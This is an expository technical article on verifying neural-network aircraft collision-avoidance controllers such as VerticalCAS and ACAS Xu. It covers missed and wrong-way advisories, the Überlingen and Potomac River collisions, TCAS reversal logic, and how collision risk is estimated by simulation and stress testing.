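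To avoid these missed alerts in VerticalCAS, Julian and colleagues froze tau at six seconds, so the controller uses the six-second advisory whenever less time remains. This cutoff fits the 5.6 seconds that a standard climb from level flight takes to gain 100 ft, since an alert can still help at six seconds but may not at five.

Freezing tau also makes the advice less precise, because the controller can no longer distinguish two seconds from six. The advice can still change as height and vertical speed change, but if the network wrongly gives "clear of conflict" at six seconds, it may keep doing so until the aircraft meet.

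### The 2019 search for dangerous silence

In this search, an advisory was dangerous if it was not "safeable", meaning that even the strongest reversal or strengthening one second later could no longer rule out an NMAC. Julian and colleagues computed the two most extreme paths the ownship could take during that second, then tested both the reversal and the strengthening from there.

Under this definition, if an encounter begins in a safeable state and the controller always gives safeable advisories, at least one way to avoid an NMAC remains at the end of every second, so an NMAC never happens. The search excluded states with no safeable advisory, because no network could give one there.

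VerticalCAS receives the time until the aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally, but not their closing speed. A head-on pair closing at 1,000 ft per second stays within that distance for only one second, whereas a pair flying in parallel might stay there indefinitely. Julian and colleagues assumed the worst case and required the aircraft to remain vertically separated from the moment they came within 500 ft. Some of the states they counted as dangerous would therefore be harmless in a fast head-on encounter.

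They searched each of the 42,032 slices with Reluplex, a program that either finds an input with a specified fault or proves that none exists. The search took 11 hours. Reluplex found a dangerous advisory in 3,957 slices, producing one counterexample for each. The counts below, summed from their published results, break down these counterexamples.

| Previous advisory | Slices with a dangerous COC | Slices with another dangerous advisory |
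|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 359 | 97 |
| Do not climb | 438 | 117 |
| Do not descend | 249 | 200 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | 284 | 143 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | 223 | 138 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | 281 | 129 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | 238 | 216 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | 324 | 127 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | 209 | 185 |
| Total | 2,605 | 1,352 |

The controller issued "clear of conflict" (COC) in 2,605 of the 3,957 counterexamples, or 66%. In 2,246 of these it dropped an alert that was already running, and in the other 359 it missed an alert when the previous advisory was also COC. Dropped alerts are not necessarily the more common failure, because they come from eight networks, which average 281 each, while all 359 missed alerts come from the one network that runs after COC. The counts also don't account for how often aircraft enter each slice.

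Part of the 66% is probably due to the definition. A "climb" advisory rules out a descent, but COC allows the pilot to climb or descend. The two extreme paths under COC therefore go in opposite directions, so more states fail the test.

COC was also dangerous in more slices after an advisory against climbing or in favour of descending (1,327) than after the opposite kind (919). The ranges of height, speed and acceleration in VerticalCAS are symmetrical, so the physics does not obviously explain the difference. Chance differences between the nine trained networks are a more likely cause. If so, retraining could move the faults elsewhere.

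When the previous advisory was COC, counterexamples were most common at a tau of about seven seconds. This is close to the time an ownship level with the intruder needs to gain 100 ft if one second of COC precedes a standard climb. The total is 6.6 seconds, or 7.9 seconds if the pilot accelerates downwards during the second of COC. With about seven seconds left, one second without an alert can therefore determine whether the ownship gains 100 ft in time.

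This result assumes that the pilot obeys at once, because the search did not include pilot delay. With the standard five-second reaction, the critical moment for a first alert would come at about 12 seconds. It could therefore be too late for an alert to help a crewed aircraft well before the network reaches the states where the search found most of its faults.

### How serious the counterexamples are

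Julian and colleagues caution that many counterexamples lie at borders that no approximate network could match exactly. Reluplex also tends to return a point on the edge of a slice, so the point's position is weak evidence of how far the fault extends.

The caution applies less clearly to COC. In one case that Julian and colleagues plotted, the aircraft were close in height with little time left, and the region where COC is dangerous reached too far into the area where the network gave COC for a slightly misplaced border to explain it. They suggested changing both the network and the policy it was trained on, so the table itself may favour COC in such states. If so, a more accurate network would reproduce the fault.

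The researchers also checked whether the counterexamples came from their approximations. The search needed straight boundaries, so they had replaced the curved edges of the dangerous regions with short line segments. For the network that runs after COC, they repeated the search with five segment lengths, from an eighth of a second to two seconds, and with approximations that made the dangerous regions slightly too large or too small. Every search found 1,476 counterexamples.

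They proposed excluding the border cases by searching only states with at least two safeable advisories. The network could then switch from one to the other anywhere within a small region. But this would also exclude every state with exactly one safeable advisory, where a wrong COC does the most harm.

Julian and Kochenderfer later obtained better results under narrower conditions. They analysed whole encounters with newer VerticalCAS networks and an intruder in level flight, and proved that no NMAC could occur if the pilot kept vertical acceleration within 8 ft/s² while the display showed COC. The proof failed at 9 ft/s², although the score table had allowed for 10.7 ft/s².

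For HorizontalCAS, the original networks passed verification only if both aircraft kept almost exactly to the assumed turn rates. Julian and Kochenderfer then reduced the table's penalty for alerting and retrained the networks. The alerting regions grew, and the proof now held for turn rates that differed from the assumed values by up to 0.2° per second, but the system alerted more often. Reducing the penalty is the most direct remedy for missed or dropped alerts, but it also causes more unnecessary ones.

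### Deliberate silence near the ground

Conventional systems make the same trade-off with fixed rules. TCAS II issues traffic advisories, which only warn the crew to look for another aircraft, and resolution advisories, which tell them to manoeuvre. It blocks all resolution advisories near the ground. This counts here as a missed alert by design, and it played a part in the collision near Washington National Airport on 29 January 2025.

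That evening, an American Airlines regional jet on approach collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) press release *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

The jet carried TCAS II, and the helicopter had no collision-avoidance system. According to the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the jet's crew heard "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before impact. The announcement gave no direction, and the airline had trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. The crew were also busy with the final part of a circling approach and saw the helicopter only about one second before the collision.

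No resolution advisory followed. TCAS II blocks these advisories below 900 ft above the ground in a descent and below 1,100 ft in a climb. Below 400 ft in a descent, it also stops announcing traffic advisories aloud but still displays the written warning. In a presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Wagner (2026) described the altitude limits as a trade-off to minimise nuisance alerts.

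The original reason for the limits has partly disappeared. When engineers set them, aircraft waiting on the ground to depart could trigger resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so these alerts can be filtered out, but nobody adjusted the limits.

The crew can know about this silence, unlike a network's error, because the cockpit display shows "TA ONLY" while the block is active and the limits are published. When a network wrongly gives COC, the display looks the same as when COC is correct. But pilots may not know the published limits. When investigators questioned five of the airline's pilots, only one knew the altitude at which TCAS stops giving resolution advisories.

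### What ACAS X would have changed

At the NTSB's request, MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter with other equipment. It ran each condition at least 100 times with different surveillance errors. The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories and followed a first resolution advisory after five seconds.

| Simulated equipment | Result |
|---|---|
| TCAS II, with resolution advisories allowed down to 300 ft | NMAC risk fell by more than 65% |
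| ACAS Xa with its present altitude limits | Traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier, but no resolution advisory |
| ACAS Xa, with resolution advisories allowed down to 300 ft | NMAC risk fell by more than 90% |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter, with the jet's TCAS II unchanged | NMAC risk fell by more than 50% |

ACAS Xr, the version of ACAS X for helicopters, is still in development. Its draft design stops alerting below 200 ft, so it also gave no alert in some runs. The laboratory expected a much larger benefit if that limit were lowered to 100 ft.

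The better logic of ACAS Xa would not have produced an instruction to manoeuvre on its own, because its standard has the same altitude limits as TCAS II. A perfect neural copy of its table would not have produced one either. Lowering the limit did, and with the limit at 300 ft, ACAS Xa performed better than TCAS II.

These figures describe one encounter that ended in a collision, so they do not show how many needless alerts the lower limits would cause in normal traffic. There could be many around this airport, where aeroplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 ft vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month between October 2021 and December 2024. An unexpected climb or descent close to the runway also carries risks.

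The NTSB put most of the responsibility on the placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach, the FAA's failure to act on earlier warnings, and heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, rather than on the missing advisory. It listed the limits of both aircraft's alerting systems as a contributing factor, but concluded that the jet's TCAS had worked as designed.

The NTSB addressed 33 of its 50 recommendations to the FAA. It asked the agency to study whether ACAS Xa could safely give advisories at lower altitudes and, if so, to require the change on all aircraft that must carry TCAS. It also wants the FAA to require ACAS X on those aircraft, both new and existing, and ACAS Xr on helicopters in the busiest airspace once the ACAS Xr standard is ready. The board also recommended requiring more aircraft to carry ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft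 broadcast. In the NTSB's simulation, a display based on ADS-B In warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision but did not tell them how to manoeuvre.

Little of this had become law by the autumn of 2026. The Senate had passed one bill in December 2025 and the House had passed the ALERT Act the following April, but as of late July the two chambers had not agreed on a common text (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). On 14 September the NTSB rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, according to an AVweb news report (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB*). One was the response on ADS-B In, for which the FAA had not said whether it would propose a rule. The report does not list the other ten, so it is unclear whether they include the response on lower altitude limits.

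## Advisories that steer towards the other aircraft

A wrong-way advisory can cause an NMAC between aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely, whereas a missed or dropped alert leaves both aircraft on the paths they were already flying.

### Unresolved and induced NMACs

An analyst can tell whether a system caused an NMAC or failed to prevent it by simulating the same encounter with and without the system. *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, a 2006 study of TCAS II by Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, names the outcomes of this comparison.

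| | NMAC without the system | No NMAC without the system |
|---|---|---|
| NMAC with the system | Unresolved | Induced |
| No NMAC with the system | Resolved | No change |

The risk ratio, the usual summary figure, adds unresolved and induced NMACs together, so it does not distinguish between them. Suppose 100 NMACs would happen with no system at all. One system prevents 90 of them and causes none, while another prevents 98 but causes eight new ones. Both leave ten NMACs, but eight of the second system's ten involve people who would have been safe without it. Their crews also had little chance to protect themselves, because procedures require them to follow an advisory at once.

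Unresolved NMACs also arise only from encounters that were already dangerous, which are rare, whereas induced NMACs can arise from any encounter in which the system issues an alert. Most TCAS II alerts occur between aircraft that air traffic control has safely separated.

Conventional systems induce NMACs too. According to the TCAS II guide on SKYbrary, safety studies found that the system would induce some, although the total with TCAS was less than a tenth of the total without it. An induced NMAC is not necessarily the system's fault. Zeitlin and colleagues point out that an altimeter error can produce one even where TCAS increased the separation.

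### Searching backwards from a collision

The clearest evidence that a neural controller can induce an NMAC comes from Bak and Tran, who tried in 2022 to prove that the 45 ACAS Xu networks were safe and found that they were not. They made the conditions as favourable as they could, with error-free sensors, an ownship that obeyed each advisory at once and turned at exactly the advised rate, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. The earlier simulations by Julian and colleagues included sensor errors and manoeuvring aircraft, either of which could have caused an NMAC, but Bak and Tran's conditions ruled out both explanations.

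Simulating every possible encounter from its start would be hopeless, so Bak and Tran worked backwards from the end. They took all the states in which the aircraft are at the same height and within 500 ft of each other, and divided them into 1,267,200 small groups. For each group, a program did the following:

1. It calculated where both aircraft were one second earlier, given the advisory that the ownship was following.
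2. It ran the networks on those earlier states and discarded any in which they would have given a different advisory.
3. It repeated both steps from the states that remained.

If no states remain, no encounter can end in that group. If the search reaches back to a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft (ten nautical miles) apart, which is beyond the system's operating range, it has traced a complete encounter that ends in an NMAC.

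The first step is exact, because the equations of motion are linear at a fixed turn rate. Let **x** hold the positions and velocities of both aircraft, and let the matrix *A* describe how they change for a given turn. Then

$$\dot{\mathbf{x}} = A\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}(t-1) = e^{-A}\,\mathbf{x}(t)$$

The second step is harder, since even a small group contains infinitely many states. Bak and Tran therefore rounded each state to a grid before passing it to a network, a step they call quantisation. The first grid had a spacing of 500 ft in position, 100 ft per second in speed and 1.5° in heading. Because the number of grid states is finite, the program can run the networks on them without analysing the inner layers. Rounding can change the advice, so Bak and Tran replayed each traced encounter on the original networks without rounding. If the replay was safe, they halved the grid spacing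 and searched again.

The first search usually found an NMAC in less than a minute, and the replays on the original networks ended in NMACs as well.

### Four encounters that ended in an NMAC

Bak and Tran published second-by-second data for four of these encounters. The distances without turns in the table below follow from the aircraft's starting positions and speeds.

| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Distance if neither aircraft turns | Final distance in the trace | Type |
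|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn at the edge of range | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 493 ft | 309 ft | Unresolved |
| Tail chase | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 4,260 ft | 254 ft | Induced |
| Fast ownship | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | About 56,000 ft | 499 ft | Induced |
| Bearing jump | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 75 ft | 471 ft | Unresolved |

In the tail chase, both aircraft were at the same height, and the intruder was approaching from behind at almost ten times the ownship's speed. When the first advisory came, the intruder was nine nautical miles away. The ownship was already about 2,400 ft to the left of the intruder's path and moving further from it, so no action was needed.

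The controller advised a weak right turn, towards the intruder's path. After about 11 seconds the two courses were parallel and some 2,600 ft apart, so the ownship would still have been safe if it had levelled its wings. But the controller went on advising right turns every second for another 43 seconds, mostly weak ones and then strong ones. By the end, the ownship had turned through almost 90 degrees and reached the intruder's path just as the intruder got there.

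The penalty for ending an alert early may have helped keep the turn going, since the parallel courses were well within the penalty's 4,000 ft limit. Bak and Tran published the advisories but not the scores, which are needed to confirm this. They also tested only the networks, not the score table. The table might have given the same advice, in which case a more accurate network would not help.

The controller also induced the NMAC in the encounter with the fast ownship, though less obviously. The aircraft were at different heights, 75 seconds from losing vertical separation. On straight courses they would have passed each other well before then and been about nine nautical miles apart when their heights met. Instead, the controller advised right turns for 70 seconds, which put the ownship on nearly the same course as the intruder, so the two were still close together when they lost vertical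 separation. Bak and Tran thought the NMAC looked avoidable if the right turn had stopped a few seconds earlier. The final distance, less than 2 ft inside the 500 ft limit, supports this.

In the bearing jump, where the advice flipped from left to right, the aircraft were already heading for an NMAC before the controller did anything, so the result counts as unresolved. That label understates the error, because the flip undid a manoeuvre that had nearly succeeded. The controller had advised weak left for 86 seconds, and if that turn had continued, the aircraft would have passed about 700 ft apart.

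In one encounter at the edge of the system's range, the turn direction was less clearly at fault. The controller advised a right turn as soon as the intruder came within 60,760 ft, but the ownship was too slow to get clear. Bak and Tran suggest a longer operating range, which would probably require retraining, or a new advisory, "do not turn". This NMAC did not count as induced, because the aircraft would have passed 493 ft apart with no turn. It would have counted as induced if that distance had been 8 ft greater.

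### What the search says about ordinary traffic

Many of the unsafe encounters involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried restricting the speeds. With the ownship at 1,000 to 1,200 ft per second and a finer grid, they proved that the quantised system was safe against intruders at any speed up to 1,200 ft per second. The proof took 32 minutes. The same approach failed for an ownship at 950 to 1,000 ft per second, which led them to the encounter at 964 ft per second.

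The safe range has little practical use, because 1,000 ft per second is about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise. The proof is also limited to networks with the rounding step in front of them. A manufacturer could install that step in the aircraft, but the advice would be slightly coarser and the controller would behave like a large lookup table.

In a second, more reassuring proof, Bak and Tran fixed the ownship's speed at 200 ft per second and the intruder's at 185, the values Julian and Kochenderfer had used in their forward proof for HorizontalCAS. At those speeds, the quantised ACAS Xu networks were safe in all 38,400 groups.

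Bak and Tran also checked how often random simulation would have found the faults. For each of two cases, they ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters under the same ideal conditions.

| Encounters | Average NMACs per 1.5 million | Fastest ownship in an NMAC, random simulation | Fastest ownship in an NMAC, backward search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, at the same height | 17.07 | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
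| Relative height changing | 0.07 | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

When relative height was changing, 150 million simulations produced only about seven near mid-air collisions, because a random start had to bring the aircraft together horizontally just as they lost vertical separation. A tester who ran a single batch would most likely have seen none and might have concluded that the networks were safe.

In the level encounters that ended in an NMAC, the intruder's speed averaged about 998 ft per second (590 knots) and the ownship's about 133 ft per second (79 knots). (One sentence in the paper swaps these figures.) Real traffic would seldom produce such a pairing. The starting states were also spread evenly over all permitted speeds and angles, so 17.07 in 1.5 million does not estimate the collision rate in real traffic.

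The bearing jump is harder to dismiss because it occurred at speeds of about 66 and 231 knots, which a small uncrewed aircraft and a faster aeroplane near an airport could plausibly have. All of these results concern networks trained on an early prototype, and the present ACAS Xu standard may behave differently.

### Crossings and reversals

In systems that advise climbs and descents, steering the wrong way usually involves a crossing, in which one aircraft passes through the other's height. If an advisory requires the ownship to cross, it must finish crossing before the two aircraft meet. TCAS II therefore selects a non-crossing advisory whenever one gives the required separation, even if crossing would give more. When both aircraft carry TCAS, their equipment exchanges messages so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

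An advisory that is a good choice when issued can become a bad one before the pilot responds. Suppose the ownship is level, 50 ft above the intruder, when "climb" appears, and its pilot starts a planned descent at 20 ft per second in the same second. When the pilot responds five seconds later, the ownship is 50 ft below the intruder. It descends another 25 ft before levelling off, then climbs back to the intruder's height about 12 seconds after the advisory. If the aircraft meet at that moment, they collide. If the pilot had ignored the advisory, the ownship would have been 190 ft below the intruder.

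This pattern appears in simulated encounters with ACAS X prototypes, which used score tables rather than neural networks. In *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017) sorted 10,000 encounters, of which 863 ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The share is high because the data came from a stress test that searched for failures. The researchers trained a decision tree whose branches are statements about the whole encounter, such as "at some point an advisory is active and the pilot is responding". The tree divided the NMACs into six categories, and the researchers described three.

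In one kind of encounter, the aircraft keep their vertical separation until one of them suddenly accelerates towards the other, in the published example five seconds before the near mid-air collision. No advisory can help a pilot who needs five seconds to react. In another, the aircraft cross early and appear to be diverging, so the system holds back its alert to avoid alerting needlessly. They then turn back towards each other, and one of the pilots starts to comply only in the last five seconds.

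In the remaining category, the two aircraft get their first advisories at different times and cross in height during the first pilot's response delay. Both pilots then do as advised, which brings the aircraft closer together. The system revises its advice, but too late. In the published example, the aircraft crossed at 21 seconds and the NMAC occurred at 39 seconds. Lee and colleagues considered such timing rare in real operations.

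Reversing the advisory, the obvious remedy, can fail for the same reason. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for encounters in which TCAS II led to an NMAC and an ACAS X prototype did not. In one, two aircraft met almost head-on at the same height, and TCAS alerted just as they crossed. Complying brought them back together, so TCAS reversed its advice. They crossed again before the pilots could respond to the reversal. Following the reversed advice then made them cross a third time, when the NMAC occurred. In another encounter, TCAS advised the aircraft to cross and then reversed the advice shortly before they did. The researchers thought that the original advisory might well have worked if TCAS had not reversed it.

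The reverse comparison found a failure by the ACAS X prototype. Two aircraft were converging vertically, each at more than 70 ft per second, and the prototype advised both to level off. They could not do so in time and crossed in altitude. The prototype then strengthened its advice in the original direction, which was now wrong. With TCAS, the same starting positions led to no advisory and no NMAC. This looks like an induced NMAC, but the comparison is imperfect because the pilots' random movements can differ once the two simulations diverge.

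Searches of equal size found 28 NMACs that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. In a separate set of 293,101 simulated encounters, ACAS Xa had about half as many crossings (1,582 against 3,196) and reversals (556 against 1,029) as TCAS. A network may not keep that advantage, since even the best small ACAS Xu networks reversed more often than their table.

### Überlingen

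The best-known collision in which an advisory sent one aircraft towards another happened near Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002. Both aircraft carried TCAS II, which does not use a neural network.

A Tupolev TU154M was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with a crew of two. Both were at 36,000 ft on crossing courses. Everyone on both aircraft died. The timeline below comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigators.

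| Seconds before the collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev TU154M |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | | Air traffic controller starts telling the crew to descend to 35,000 ft |
| 36 | "Descend, descend" | "Climb, climb", as the crew begin to descend |
| 29 | | Air traffic controller repeats the instruction |
| 22 | "Increase descent" | |
| 13 | Crew report "TCAS descent" | |
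| 8 | | "Increase climb" |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft |

The Boeing's crew followed their advisory within about two seconds. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, and the instructor in command replied that air traffic control was guiding them down. The crew kept descending. The BFU found the regulations and manuals on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory.

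The air traffic controller did not know about either advisory. He was working alone at two screens, and technicians had taken the main telephone lines and the visual conflict warning out of service. Another aircraft was calling when the Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent, and he missed the report.

According to the BFU, the controller's instruction came too late to keep the required separation but would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not issued advisories, because the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed level. By the strict definition, TCAS induced the collision. Yet the two advisories were compatible, and the aircraft would have moved apart vertically if both crews had obeyed them. The BFU identified two immediate causes, the late instruction from air traffic control and the Tupolev crew's descent against their advisory.

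### The change to the reversal logic

TCAS could have resolved the conflict by reversing both advisories, so that the Boeing climbed while the Tupolev continued to descend. Version 7.0, then in use, allowed such reversals between two aircraft with TCAS, but two features of its logic prevented a reversal in this case.

First, the logic predicted the result of an advisory on the assumption that its own crew would follow it. A climb by the Tupolev would have resolved the conflict, so the logic could keep advising one even as it descended. Second, the logic would not reverse an advisory if the converging aircraft stayed within 100 ft of each other in height, as they can when both descend at similar rates from the same level. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots, lists this flaw as a contributory factor at Überlingen and in an accident near Yaizu, Japan, in 2001.

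Zeitlin and colleagues counted 12 known events of this kind since the end of 2000, and estimated that the flaw would cause one mid-air collision in Europe every four years. The estimate is based on only two events at one airline, and the top of its 95% confidence range is about 30 times the bottom. But a later European analysis reported by FlightGlobal identified eight other events in five years and concluded that only chance had prevented a collision in each.

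European specialists had proposed a correction by 2004, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), and it became part of version 7.1, whose standard appeared in June 2008. The new logic monitors the aircraft's vertical speed. If the crew are not complying, it bases its prediction on the aircraft's actual motion rather than on the advisory. It also relaxes the 100 ft restriction.

The change reduced the probability of an NMAC by 46% in simulations of the encounters it was meant to fix. The reduction was about 50% at most heights but only 24% in the lowest band, where the first advisory comes 15 to 20 seconds before the aircraft meet. That leaves little time to notice that a crew is not complying and then reverse the advisory.

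The change can also cause an NMAC that version 7.0 would have prevented. If every pilot followed every advisory, the new logic would do slightly more harm than good, although both risks would be tiny. Zeitlin and colleagues put the break-even point at about 99% compliance. Radar data from the Boston area suggested that actual compliance was far lower, with most pilots failing to respond promptly and correctly and a relatively high share moving in the opposite direction to the advisory.

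## Estimating collision risk by simulation

The new TCAS reversal logic prevents some NMACs and causes a few others, so its value depends on how often each kind of encounter occurs. The same is true when a network replaces a score table. Flight tests cannot show whether such a change reduces collision risk overall, because crews can fly only a limited number of encounters and must stay safely apart. According to Katz and colleagues, the two major flight tests during the development of ACAS Xa covered 279 scripted encounters. Analysts therefore estimate collision risk by simulating very large numbers of encounters.

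### Generating the encounters

An encounter model describes how aircraft behave when they come close to each other and how likely each behaviour is. Katz and colleagues report that the US models behind ACAS X came from nine months of radar tracks over much of the continental United States. Analysts found the close encounters in those tracks, extracted variables such as height, speed and turn rate, and fitted a Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables that describe how the variables depend on each other. Higher aircraft tend to fly faster, for example, so a model that chose height and speed independently would produce many unrealistic combinations.

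A typical model uses two of these networks. One samples a starting state for both aircraft, and the other samples the changes during the next second, given the current state. A program repeats the second step until it has two complete flight paths. If air traffic control is handling both aircraft, the model samples their paths jointly, because a controller's intervention affects both. It samples each path separately for aircraft flying under visual rules without a controller's help.

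The international standard prescribes its own encounter model, which the Civil Aviation Authority of Sri Lanka's *Conformance to Annex-10-Aeronautical Telecommunications Vol. IV* (2022) reproduces. This model starts from the moment of closest approach and builds both paths outwards, from 40 seconds before it to 10 seconds after. It sorts encounters by four features:

- the height band (six bands)
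- whether each aircraft is level, climbing or descending, and whether the two cross in height (19 classes)
- the vertical separation at closest approach (nine or ten bins)
- which aircraft has the higher transponder address, since the address determines which system leads the coordination (two orderings)

Each combination needs at least 500 random encounters, so a full evaluation takes a little over a million. Analysts then weight the results by how common each combination is.

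There are too few radar tracks of uncrewed aircraft to build a model of this kind. Stroeve notes in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that the developers of ACAS Xu also used models of crewed aircraft.

### Computing the risk ratio

A program simulates each encounter with and without the system. Without it, both aircraft follow the paths that the model generated. With it, simulated sensors measure the intruder every second, the controller issues an advisory, and a simulated pilot responds. Under the international standard, the simulated pilot waits five seconds before following a first advisory and then accelerates at 0.25 g. When the advisory changes, the delay is usually 2.5 seconds, and the acceleration rises to 0.35 g for a reversal or an advisory to climb or descend faster.

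Let *U* be the number of unresolved NMACs, *R* the number that the system resolved and *I* the number that it induced. If all encounters carry equal weight, then

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{U+I}{U+R} = \frac{U}{U+R} + \frac{I}{U+R}$$

Suppose 100 encounters end in an NMAC without the system. With it, 8 of them still do, along with 2 that were safe before. The risk ratio is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10, so the system removes 90% of the risk but induces a fifth of the remaining NMACs. That fraction is uncertain because an observed count of two is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an expected count from about 0.2 to 7.

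A simulation can reveal induced NMACs only if the model includes encounters that would have passed safely. The standard model includes vertical separations of up to 1,000 ft, but when analysts use it to calculate the risk ratio, the aircraft always pass within 500 ft horizontally. This horizontal limit suits a system that advises only climbs and descents, which leave the horizontal paths unchanged, but it would not suit one that advises turns. In Bak and Tran's tail chase, the aircraft would have passed 4,260 ft apart if neither had turned, so a model with this limit would never have generated that encounter.

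### What the standards require

The international standard limits the risk ratio in three cases. The limits usually quoted are 0.18 when the intruder has no system, 0.32 when it has one but flies as if it had none, and 0.04 when both aircraft have the same system and respond to it. The second limit is the loosest, probably because the intruder's equipment still coordinates with the ownship's, which restricts the ownship's choice of direction even though the intruder does not manoeuvre.

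The standard bases its performance requirements on what TCAS II version 7.1 achieved. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS reduces the risk by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of 0.125) when one aircraft has it, and about 62 (a risk ratio of 0.016) when both have it and respond.

The standard also requires that performance not "degrade abruptly" when the sensor errors, pilot responses or mix of encounters differ from those assumed. This requirement matters for any controller optimised under one set of assumptions.

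Requirements for small uncrewed aircraft are still changing. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) covers encounters between these aircraft and crewed aircraft in low- and medium-risk airspace. ASTM has since proposed *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements*, which would reconsider the risk ratios in light of newer research, including ASSURE's *Risk Ratio Validation* (2024).

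### How small a difference a simulation can detect

A simulated NMAC count varies by chance. If encounters are independent and carry equal weight, a count of *n* has a standard deviation of about √*n*. To compare counts from two separate simulations of the same size, an analyst can divide their difference by its standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{n_1-n_2}{\sqrt{n_1+n_2}}$$

Values between −2 and 2 can easily arise by chance. The ACAS Xu simulations by Julian and colleagues, each of 10 million encounters, give these results under the same assumptions:

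| Networks compared with the revised score table | NMACs with the networks | NMACs with the table | Difference | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First array of 45 small networks | 1,846 | 1,472 | 374 | 6.5 |
| Final array, trained with online costs | 1,451 | 1,472 | −21 | −0.4 |

The first array's excess is far too large to be explained by chance. Julian and colleagues would have needed about 250 million encounters for each controller to establish a difference as small as the final array's 1.4%.

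This arithmetic changes if both controllers fly the same encounters. Suppose 1,400 encounters ended in an NMAC with both controllers. Those don't help determine which is better, so the comparison depends on the 72 NMACs that occurred only with the table and the 51 that occurred only with the networks. The difference is still 21, but its standard deviation falls from 54 to 11, and *z* becomes −1.9. Pairing would therefore bring the result close to the usual threshold without more encounters.

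Weighting changes it too. Analysts often generate dangerous encounters more frequently than they occur in traffic, then give each a smaller weight to compensate. Katz and colleagues explain that this technique, importance sampling, helps when NMACs are so rare that ordinary sampling would need billions of encounters. The number of simulated NMACs can then be misleading. For NMACs with weights *w*, the effective count is

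$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

If 990 NMACs each have a weight of 1 and ten each have a weight of 100, the effective count is 39. The relative standard error is about 16%, compared with 3% for 1,000 equally weighted NMACs.

*A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa* (van Beek, 2021) studied individual encounters and simulated each one 10,000 times, based partly on a rule of thumb that a rare event should occur about 100 times. A count of 100 still has a 95% margin of error of about ±20%.

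### How ACAS Xa compares with TCAS II

ICAO's *Proposals for the amendment of Annex 10, Volume IV* (2020) stated that ACAS Xa would make a near mid-air collision (NMAC) about 20% less likely compared with TCAS II version 7.1. Lee and colleagues reproduce MIT Lincoln Laboratory's results for three sets of encounters. LLCEM is the laboratory's radar-based model of US airspace.

| Encounter set | Encounters | NMACs per 10,000, TCAS II | NMACs per 10,000, ACAS Xa | Reduction |
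|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.179 | 1.744 | About 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.361 | 3.627 | About 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 410.6 | 187.3 | About 54% |

ACAS Xa did better in every set, but how much better depended heavily on the encounters. Its NMAC probability was also more than 100 times higher in SA01 than in LLCEM. An NMAC probability therefore means little without its encounter set, and the ACAS Xu figures above cannot be used to judge whether ACAS Xu is safer than ACAS Xa.

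These probabilities are per encounter, so the NMAC rate per flight hour is also proportional to how often aircraft have encounters of the simulated kind. If an aircraft had one every 1,000 flight hours, a probability of 1.472 in 10,000 would mean one NMAC in about 6.8 million flight hours.

The NTSB reported more recent ACAS X simulations in 2026, but they covered only the Potomac collision, so they cannot give a risk ratio for general traffic.

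### Adaptive stress testing

Random simulation spends nearly all its time on encounters that end safely. Adaptive stress testing, the method Lee and colleagues used to compare ACAS X with TCAS, searches for the most likely path to an NMAC. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the highest reward. The program chooses events in the encounter that would otherwise be random, such as a pilot's next change in turn or climb rate, while the collision-avoidance system responds normally.

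If *x* is the event chosen at each step and *s* the state of the simulation, the aim is to find

$$\max_{x_0,\ldots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that } s_T \text{ is an NMAC}$$

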